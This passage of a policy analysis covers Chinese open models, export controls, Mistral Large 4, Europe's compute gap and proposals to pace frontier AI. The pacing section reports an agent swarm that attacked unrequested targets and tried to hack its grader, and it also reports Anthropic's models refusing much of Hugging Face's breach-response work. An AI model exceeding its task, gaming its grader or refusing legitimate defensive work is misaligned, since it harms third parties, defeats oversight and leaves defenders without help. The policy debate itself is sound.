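Open models also bring China users and political influence. In June 2026, when a controversy over access to Anthropic's models made foreign customers nervous, Z.ai advertised its new open model as a safer choice because nobody could withdraw it. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. That probably overstates their popularity, because many customers of American companies buy access from them directly. Beijing promotes open models through WAICO, a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting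 Back from WAIC 2026* counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy.

The disadvantage of releasing models openly is that competitors get them too. Other cloud companies can sell access to them, and American developers can study them. This matters more as Chinese developers list on the stock market and need revenue. Baidu and ByteDance already keep their best models closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025, though it later published a version of Qwen3.8-Max.

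The state may also want fewer releases. In June 2026, officials began discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models, with options ranging from registration to keeping the most capable ones inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Yet leaders of Chinese AI companies told Asia Society that nobody had pressed them to close their models. If anything, the October draft favors openness, since publishing a model takes it outside the controls. But the ministry also promises "simplified licensing" for open-source exports, which suggests that a few new releases may need approval first.

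A closed Chinese model would have to run on Chinese-controlled chips for every foreign user. As long as American export controls keep those chips scarce, Chinese developers have a strong reason to continue publishing their model weights.

### The response to the November rule

The day after BIS issued its rule on rented data centres, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. It also asked for talks, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule still took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls.

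Five days later, Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. China thus passed up an obvious chance to retaliate. A researcher at a Chinese government institute called the extension a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

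China does sometimes carry out its threats. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) reports that in August China answered American import bans on telecoms equipment and other goods with five measures, including tighter controls on drone parts and penalties for seven American companies. Beijing may be saving a new ban on mineral exports for a more serious dispute, because it would endanger the whole truce, including the lower tariffs. A former Chinese diplomat told Reuters that China now keeps its promises step by step so that it has something to withhold if Washington gets tougher.

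The short extensions give Beijing several chances to reconsider. The truce and the rare-earth suspension expire on 10 January and the gallium suspension on 27 January, all before 17 February, when existing foreign data centres with large Chinese customers will need American licences.

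## Europe as a competitor

European companies can buy as many of Nvidia's chips as they can afford, and the Dutch company ASML supplies every advanced chip factory outside China. Europe is nevertheless behind China in frontier AI. It has one well-funded developer of general-purpose language models, Mistral, whose best model is closer to good Chinese models than to the leading American ones.

### Mistral's newest model

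Mistral launched a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. It scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ranked 64th of 225 models (商傳媒, *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分*, 2026). Open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot also scored higher (Downing, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 later that month, before the index changed.

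Even so, Large 4 was a big step for Mistral. Its previous flagship, Large 3, from December 2025, scores only 9 points in Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*. Comparing the two models' scores exaggerates the improvement, because Large 3 answers without reasoning first.

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and called it the best open-weight model for coding. The table shows the comparisons Mistral published.

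| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 41% | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 19.7% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 36% | 41% | 57% |

Mistral's coding lead is thin. When Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode itself, DeepSeek's October version of V4.1 Flash scored 28%, well above Mistral's figure for Large 4. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights, so Mistral could leave it out of the comparison. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, also called Large 4 the best open model for cybersecurity. Mistral's own chart, however, shows two Chinese models ahead of it.

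Large 4 has the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing and then patching real security flaws. Mistral explains that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Large 4's willingness to do it is an advantage for a company defending its own network, but the score gap is weak evidence of which model is more capable. Maier's (2026) verdict of "mid-pack" in *Le Chonk on the Scales* seems fair.

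### How far behind is it?

Mistral's lag behind American models has varied a lot. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 scored 128.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about level with American models five or six months older. Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 135.3, slightly below OpenAI's o1-preview, which was eight months older. By February 2026, Mistral had not beaten Medium 3's score and was almost 18 months behind.

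Large 4's lag can only be estimated by comparing it with similar Chinese models. Mistral says the preview was better at coding than DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro. If the two are equally capable overall, Large 4 matches American models from February 2026 and was nearly nine months behind when its weights came out. If it is only as good as the original V4 Pro, it matches GPT-5 and was almost 15 months behind. Chinese developers have usually trailed American ones by five to nine months, so Europe is probably a few months behind China, with the smallest gap in coding.

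The size of the training run doesn't explain the difference. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for about two months. At roughly 36,000 TPP each, the chips have the arithmetic capacity of about 8,600 H100s, so the run took around 12.6 million H100-hours, four and a half times what DeepSeek used for V3. At V3's efficiency, that comes to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

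Mistral probably has fewer chips than DeepSeek for work other than large training runs. The cluster that trained Large 4 draws ten megawatts, which Stock called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips in early 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, and could test many more ideas than Mistral before committing to a large run.

### Compute, investment and other developers

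The European Union had about 5% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of large AI clusters, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips. If the EU still has 5% at the end of 2026, it would have about 2.8 million of the 55 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide by then, compared with around 4.5 million available to China.

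These figures count chips by location, and American cloud companies own many of the chips in Europe. Europe's best-known public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, nearly three times the capacity of the cluster that trained Large 4. But scientists from many fields share it, so no European developer can simply take it over for two months.

American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to Stanford figures that Davies (2025) reports. Stanford also counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States that year. Britain, Sweden, France and Germany together received about $13 billion, more than China's $9 billion. Private investment therefore explains Europe's gap with the United States better than its gap with China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI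 out of their profits from other businesses, and Europe has no comparable technology companies.

Germany's Aleph Alpha was once another contender, but it left the frontier race to sell software to businesses about a year after securing a €500 million investment package, according to EU Alternative's *The State of European AI*. Other European companies lead in narrower fields, as Black Forest Labs does in image generation and DeepL in translation. AMI Labs, founded in Paris by the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, rankings of language models understate Europe's chances, but AMI Labs hasn't yet shown that he is right.

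The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, has people who can build a frontier model but has no frontier model of its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its staff there do much of the work on Gemini. Rankings count Gemini as American because Google owns the company, the weights and the chips. Britain's example makes it hard to attribute Europe's position to a lack of talent.

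### What holds Europe back

Europe's most obvious obstacle is a lack of capital. Even Mistral's record €3 billion funding round would have paid for only about five months of OpenAI's projected research and development compute in 2025. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that funds in the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States and 40% in China. Almost 30% of the European startups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

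Electricity is expensive too, but its price matters less than the wait for a grid connection. Draghi put industrial prices in the EU at two to three times American levels. Running a ten-megawatt cluster for two months takes about 15 million kilowatt-hours. If European power costs an extra eight cents per kilowatt-hour, training Large 4 in France instead of the United States added roughly $1.2 million to the bill, a trivial sum for a company that has just raised €3 billion. The research group Ember found in 2025 that data centres in Europe's established hubs waited seven to ten years on average to be connected, which makes a site there practically useless to a developer at the present speed of AI progress.

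Europe's market is also divided. A startup that wants to sell across the EU faces 27 systems of company, tax and employment law and 24 official languages. American cloud companies already serve most large customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, so much of what European businesses spend on AI helps pay for American data centres and models.

Europe may now be losing fewer staff to the United States. HumanXAI (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. It adds that people who don't go to America may stay where they are, move to Singapore or leave the field. American laboratories in Europe have helped the region as well as hurt it, since Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

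### Is the AI Act to blame?

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones such as hiring, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations have extra duties, including risk assessments and incident reports. Large 4 probably exceeds that threshold.

Critics of the AI Act are right that compliance is largely a fixed cost, which makes it a heavier burden for Mistral than for Google. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Mistral and ASML, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main obligations for two years because the rules were unclear. An investor choosing between Paris and San Francisco might reasonably count that uncertainty against Paris. The European Commission partly conceded the argument in November 2025, when it proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

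The timing suggests that the EU's AI Act is not a main cause of Europe's lag in frontier AI. The Act's first prohibitions took effect in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, and its duties on general-purpose models followed that August. Europe was already behind in 2024, when it produced three notable models to America's 40. The Act also applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to comply with it too.

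Britain has no such law, plenty of researchers and easier access to venture capital than most of the EU, yet no independent British company has a general-purpose model better than Mistral's. Mistral has gone from Large 3 to Large 4 with the Act's duties in force. The Act may well slow businesses that want to use AI in regulated areas, which would shrink developers' home market. But it explains much less of Europe's shortage of frontier models than the lack of capital and large technology companies does. Older European privacy rules may have done more than the Act to limit training data, though that is hard to measure.

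### The plans

The European Commission published its AI Continent plan in April 2025. Its largest item is a set of "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Public and private investors would fund them jointly.

| Plan | Money or size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI, the EU's overall investment target | €200 billion, public and private | Announced February 2025 |
| Up to five gigafactories | €20 billion of that total | Set out in April 2025 |
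| OpenEuroLLM, a joint project for open multilingual models | €37.4 million | Began February 2025 |
| ASML's investment in Mistral | €1.3 billion for about 11% | September 2025 |
| Mistral's data centre south of Paris | $830 million in debt, for 13,800 Nvidia chips | Loan announced March 2026 |
| Mistral's data centre in Sweden | €1.2 billion | Due to open in 2027 |
| Campus near Paris with Nvidia, the Emirati fund MGX and the French state bank | 1.4 gigawatts | First phase due in 2028 |

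Five gigafactories with 100,000 Blackwell chips each would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2, a single American data centre, already has roughly that capacity. The budget looks tight even for this, because 500,000 chips at $50,000 each, including their share of a server, would cost $25 billion, excluding land and electrical transformers. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the money, but American companies will be buying those too.

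Mistral's own plans are smaller and more focused. It aims for 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, 20 times that of the cluster behind Large 4. That could power about 75,000 similar chips, enough for a much larger training run, but Mistral would need most of them for customers.

A joint European frontier model is further off. OpenEuroLLM brings together about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, but its budget is just over 1% of Mistral's latest funding round. Spreading such a modest budget over many countries is politically convenient, but it is a poor way to train one very large model. In October 2025 the Commission also promised a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together.

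ASML's stake in Mistral gave Mistral a wealthy, patient shareholder and gave ASML a partner for using AI in its machines. It did not give Mistral preferential access to chips, because ASML sells machines to chipmakers and does not make chips itself.

### Could the United States slow Europe?

Washington has already prepared to limit Europe's supply of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put ten EU members in its top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It gave each of the other 17 a three-year allowance. The cluster that trained Large 4 would have used about a sixth of that allowance, so a capped country such as Poland could have hosted it. A gigafactory would have needed more than four times the allowance, and a capped country could have hosted one only through an operator vetted by BIS. The rule would also have split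 the EU's single market, in which companies normally move goods across borders without permission. EU commissioners protested on the day the rule came out, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later.

A full embargo would do much more damage. In the lag formula used for China, the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold. If Europe got no more chips, it would gain only from better methods, and its lag would grow by almost seven months every year. China can partly replace Nvidia with Huawei, but Europe has no company making comparable AI chips in volume. The United States could therefore slow Europe more easily than China. But an embargo would punish US allies and some of Nvidia's best customers, which is the main reason to doubt that the United States would try it.

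American companies can also withhold models, either by choice or on government orders. In May 2026, Superintelligence's *The cyber sovereignty gap, measured* described how European institutions had been left out of early access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that AI developers may now have to consider checking their users' nationality.

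Brussels had to negotiate with the White House for access because Anthropic could not restore it alone, according to The Next Web (2026). The department revoked the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert), so the cut-off lasted 18 days. It was a serious failure for companies that had built products on Fable 5, and it showed that Washington could cut off access again without warning.

The order probably didn't delay Mistral at all, and may have helped it. The European Commission cited the order as proof that Europe needs technological autonomy (Jones, 2026, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*). Stock told Fortune that "business continuity" had become the top request from customers in regulated industries. Nobody else can switch off a model whose weights are on a customer's own servers. Restricting American models therefore sends money to European developers,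 but they would lose hardware if the United States restricted chips.

It also sends customers to China. When the AI platform Hugging Face was responding to a breach in July, Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so its team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Stock warns that Chinese models could come under export controls or secretly leak a company's data. He sells an alternative, but the October draft of China's export rules gives weight to his concern about controls.

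An order like the one in June would be awkward to apply to Google because it would lock many of Google DeepMind's London researchers out of models they had helped to build. It would also slow an American company more than any European one.

### How much leverage is ASML?

Europe could threaten to retaliate by restricting exports of ASML's EUV machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can't expand their most advanced production without them, and Nvidia can't replace TSMC as its manufacturer. In theory, this leverage is at least as strong as any the United States has.

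Stopping deliveries of new chipmaking machines would take effect slowly. TSMC would keep the machines it already has, and AI chips take up only a small share of leading-edge wafers, so TSMC could give Nvidia a larger share of existing production and make phone makers wait. Ending maintenance would disrupt production sooner, but it would also reduce the supply of chips to Europe, which buys from the same factories.

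ASML isn't fully under European control. Its EUV light sources come from San Diego, so an American ban on parts could stop its production. The Dutch government decides on export licences, and restricting them would mean sacrificing sales by its most valuable company for the sake of the whole EU. The threat to withhold ASML's machines is most useful as a deterrent against a full chip embargo, and much less credible as a response to an 18-day loss of access to Claude.

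### The comparison with China

Europe shows that legal access to chips isn't enough to produce a frontier model. Its companies have never faced controls like those on China, yet they appear to be further behind the United States than Chinese companies are. A country also needs companies willing to spend billions on research before they have the revenue, and enough customers to pay for it later.

Europe could buy chips and mostly didn't, while China couldn't freely buy the best ones but still obtained millions through legal purchases, renting and smuggling. Europe may therefore have less compute than China despite facing fewer legal obstacles, which is what you would expect if compute is necessary. The comparison doesn't show that chips, or the controls on China, matter little.

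China and Europe also differ in ways unrelated to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China, so Chinese developers have a large home market to themselves, while Mistral has to compete with Claude and GPT for customers at home. China's largest technology companies also have far more money than Mistral. Either difference could put China ahead of Europe even if export controls delayed Chinese developers by several months.

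Large 4 suggests that a modest cluster is enough to follow the frontier about a year behind, at least while other developers publish their methods. Mistral's expansion will be a better test of how much chips matter. If its lag falls well below nine months once it has 20 times the power, while its staff, customers and regulators stay much the same, a lack of chips was a large part of the problem. If the lag barely changes, Europe's difficulties have other causes, though China's might still come from the controls.

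## What would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down

The heads of several American AI companies now say they want to slow down. Supporters call this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If these companies slowed down and Chinese developers carried on as before, China would catch up, so every serious proposal for pacing has to deal with rivals.

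### The proposals

The debate took off on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

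Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed slowing down two days earlier. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, in a reply quoted in Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*.

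In November, Amodei (2026) outlined an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The South Korean news site 아이뉴스24 reports in *"美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"* (2026) that Anthropic recently delayed training a model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days after developing a next-generation model.

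OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

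OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. The measure is cheap to calculate, but it mostly reflects pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at reasoning and long tasks without improving its perplexity, so developers could keep advancing under a perplexity limit. Anyone can calculate the perplexity of an open-weight model like Kimi K3. For a closed model, outsiders would need the developer's help.

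### Which rivals matter

American companies' closest rivals are each other. On the Artificial Analysis index, only three points separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early December, while the best Chinese model was far behind. A six-week delay would use up about a sixth of an eight-month lead over China, but it could easily put the leading company behind an American rival. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

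David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that OpenAI and Anthropic are free to slow down on their own if they think their models are dangerous, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). He added that giving up some performance for reliability is good business anyway. That may be true of a short delay, but a company that slowed down for a year could lose its customers to a less cautious competitor, and the frontier would move almost as fast as before. Amodei wants companies to coordinate instead, though he says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He is presumably thinking of antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

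Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, so Chinese participation isn't essential at first. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that reached a capability limit would have to stop there until it had better safeguards, while a Chinese developer outside the agreement could keep going. A capability limit therefore needs China's agreement sooner than a speed limit does, unless safeguards improve quickly.

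### What China would still have

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that American companies should slow down together even if no deal with China is possible. For that decision, they think the current gap matters less than what it would become during the slowdown. That depends on how much of China's capability is home-grown and how much it derives from the United States, through channels such as smuggled chips and distillation. Their list of channels also includes practice tasks for reinforcement learning that Chinese developers buy.

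An American slowdown would also slow some of the derived progress. If Claude improved half as fast, so would the answers that a Chinese developer can train on. But Nvidia would keep improving its chips even if Anthropic delayed a training run, and smugglers would have as many to sell as before, or more if American developers bought fewer. Smuggled and rented chips would therefore continue to contribute to progress during a slowdown, as home-grown capability would, unless Washington cut them off separately.

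Chinese developers would keep their efficient methods if American developers slowed down. They have had good reason to work on these methods. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some of the methods come from American research, but the engineers who know how to apply and improve them are in China.

### How long would the lead last?

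The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published forecast. It measures progress in months at the old pace. Suppose the leader cuts its pace to a fraction s, and a share d of the follower's pace depends on the leader and slows in proportion. Each month, the leader advances by s months and the follower by

(1 − d) + d × s.

The follower therefore gains (1 − d)(1 − s) months on the leader every month. If the gap is G months at the start, it closes in

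T = G / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) months.

A follower eight months behind a leader that slows to half speed catches up in 16 months if none of its progress depends on the leader, and in 32 months if half of it does. The table shows other cases with the same gap.

| Leader's new pace | Months until the gap closes, d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters speed | 32 | 43 | 64 |
| Half speed | 16 | 21 | 32 |
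| Quarter speed | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| Full stop | 8 | 11 | 16 |

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but it doesn't gain any more time for safety work before the follower catches up. In T months the leader makes s × T months of progress, so it reaches each new level of capability later than it would have, and by the end the delay is

(1 − s) × T = G / (1 − d).

The formula does not depend on the leader's pace. For example, if d is zero, stopping completely for eight months and working at half speed for 16 months both gain eight months.

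Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead is correct if d is zero, but too strict if d is positive. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If American developers start with an eight-month lead, they need a d of one-third to gain one year and two-thirds to gain two.

Nobody has measured d, but distillation gives a rough starting point. It probably puts Chinese developers two or three months ahead of where they would otherwise be. That advantage would mostly disappear by the time they drew level, because they would gain little from distilling models no better than their own. So they would have to make up ten or eleven months, instead of eight, by themselves, which corresponds to a d of between 0.2 and 0.27. If American developers worked at half speed, their lead would last 20 to 22 months.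 Copied methods and American research tools would raise d further, so gaining a year seems possible but gaining two doesn't, at least without further limits on China.

The United States could also cut off the derived capability before slowing down. The follower's pace would fall to 1 − d immediately, and the leader could slow to the same pace without losing any of its lead. With a d of 0.25, American developers could work at three-quarters speed indefinitely. This is a good argument for Amodei's combination of slower development and tighter controls. Anthropic has argued that closing the leaks in chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, enough for the whole extra year or two even if d were then zero. But that would be larger than the lead on almost any model since early 2025, and some leaks, such as published research, are impossible to close.

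### What could change the answer

The relevant gap is the forward-looking one, and estimates of it are uncertain by several months. If American developers planned to use up all eight months and the real gap was five, they would lose the lead three months earlier than they expected. They would be wiser to plan on using perhaps half of the estimated gap.

American developers that slowed down could speed up again if Chinese models came too close. They would still have their chips and researchers, and the United States would still have far more compute than China. However, a new training run takes months, and a government that waited for clear evidence from public tests might act too late.

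As the gap closed, Americans could learn more from Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. A Chinese company that took the lead and still published its weights would help its American competitors keep up. Beijing might not allow such publication for long, since its draft export rules already cover the world's most capable unpublished models.

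The largest uncertainty is AI that speeds up AI research. In the column on why American models have pulled ahead, 祁 suggests that recursive self-improvement may now matter more than compute, distillation or efficient engineering. If so, companies with the best models can use them to improve faster, which widens their lead further. An American company that slowed down would give up some of that advantage.

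The same process could help China later. If the leader works at half speed and d is zero, Chinese developers would take eight months to reach the level at which the American slowdown began, and the gap would then be four months. If models at that level doubled the speed of Chinese research, while a speed limit kept American companies from using theirs the same way, the remaining gap would close in less than three months. The lead would last under 11 months in total instead of 16. China's chip shortage would weaken this effect, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Even so, a limit on recursive self-improvement is probably the part of Amodei's plan that most needs Chinese participation.

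### Critics and replies

Some critics think any slowdown would give China the lead. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, writing that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and adds that China is already winning in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. Amodei wants a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Leavy therefore expects his plan to discourage American companies from publishing their models' weights.

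Leavy has a point about open weights, but it applies mainly to the most capable models, and a law could exempt weaker ones. China also took the lead in open-weight models before anyone slowed down, because most leading American developers chose to keep their best models closed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to the main objection by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. American developers could easily spend a few extra months on testing without losing their current lead, but a two-year slowdown would probably erase it.

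Bauschard, who thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than shown, also finds a contradiction in Amodei's warning. Amodei fears that AI could escape human control, yet when he discusses China he seems to assume that AI will obey whichever government owns it. This isn't quite fair to Amodei, who says that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems and would be dangerous even if they didn't. But the objection does show that the right policy depends on which danger is greater. A joint slowdown is worth more than staying ahead if the main danger is losing control. If it is Chinese military power, a government would need to know which military capabilities China was about to gain.

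Others object to letting companies set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf expects evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would have a good reason not to offend a company that might later hire them.

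In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by asking for a law with audits and speed limits that would bind his own company. He doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or whether they could stop a training run. A legal speed limit could also benefit today's leading companies, which would stay in front if every company had to improve at the same rate. Thompson (2026) writes in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing may be sincere but would also give the leading developers time to deal with problems created by their own rapid progress.

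*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast frontier AI advances. The assembly would represent the world's population and be independent of companies and governments. OpenAI also says society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. An assembly's decision could have more legitimacy than a chief executive's, but enforcing it would still depend on the US and Chinese governments.

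### Talking to Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on one modest measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced it in September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and Amodei welcomes it in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline won't slow anyone's AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese network on its own initiative, Beijing would need to hear quickly that Washington hadn't ordered the attack.

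Persuading Chinese officials that the risks are real might also help. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that a slowdown needs China to be "properly scared" of AI, and incident reports would be more convincing than essays by a competitor. In a post on 7 December, Amodei suggested that Beijing might slow down because AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

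American domestic policy is moving in a similar direction. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. Advocating such steps is weaker than requiring them, but it would be easier to ask Chinese companies to accept inspectors if American companies already had them.

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. China belongs to the G20, so it would at least take part in the discussion. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not a limit on the pace of development. That probably makes it easier to sign but less useful for controlling that pace.

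Amodei says he would join a worldwide pause if it included China and everyone could verify it, though he thinks one is unlikely. He warns that without strict verification, the United States could hold back its own AI and later find that China had continued.

### Checking compliance through compute

Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so it is easier to monitor than most software development. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 operations, Huawei's Horinger site could reach that limit in six weeks. The site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, and this estimate assumes they all run at a third of their top speed, about the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3. Analysts can see a site like Horinger in satellite images and estimate its power use, but they can't tell from the images whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

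Inspectors would need information from inside the data centers. Chips could keep tamper-resistant records of their work, and developers could save copies of a model at regular points during training. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training on trusted chips and check that the result matches the next saved copy, using only a small fraction of the original compute. But the inspector would need access to the training data and code, which neither country would willingly show the other. The check might therefore have to take place on sealed machines that reveal only whether the copies match.

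Limits on computing operations also become less effective as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can get the same result with a third of the operations a year later, so the limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year to hold capability steady. Reinforcement learning is harder to monitor than pre-training because most of the work resembles running a model for users and doesn't need to happen at one site.

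An inspector also has to know where the chips are. Estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 run from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference between those figures is larger than the combined capacity of a dozen sites like Horinger, so China could hide a large project by running it on unrecorded chips. Better chip tracking would therefore help an arms-control agreement as well as export controls. Two recent American proposals call for investment in verification technology. RAND's strategy for superintelligence, described in Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, also calls for more visibility into compute at home and abroad. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* specifies technology that would work between parties who don't trust each other.

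### Do export controls help or hinder a deal?

Supporters of export controls see them as leverage. Noahpinion lists extending the American lead among their benefits, since it would give more time to manage risks and strengthen the American position. Anthropic thinks a larger lead would help safety talks with China. A country with few chips can't easily win a race, so it has more reason to accept an agreement to end one. If China broke the agreement, its chip shortage would also limit the damage.

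Beijing sees the combination of talks and controls as bad faith. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times said that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time, and one noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the controls more broadly, as part of a zero-sum view of AI that makes conflict more likely.

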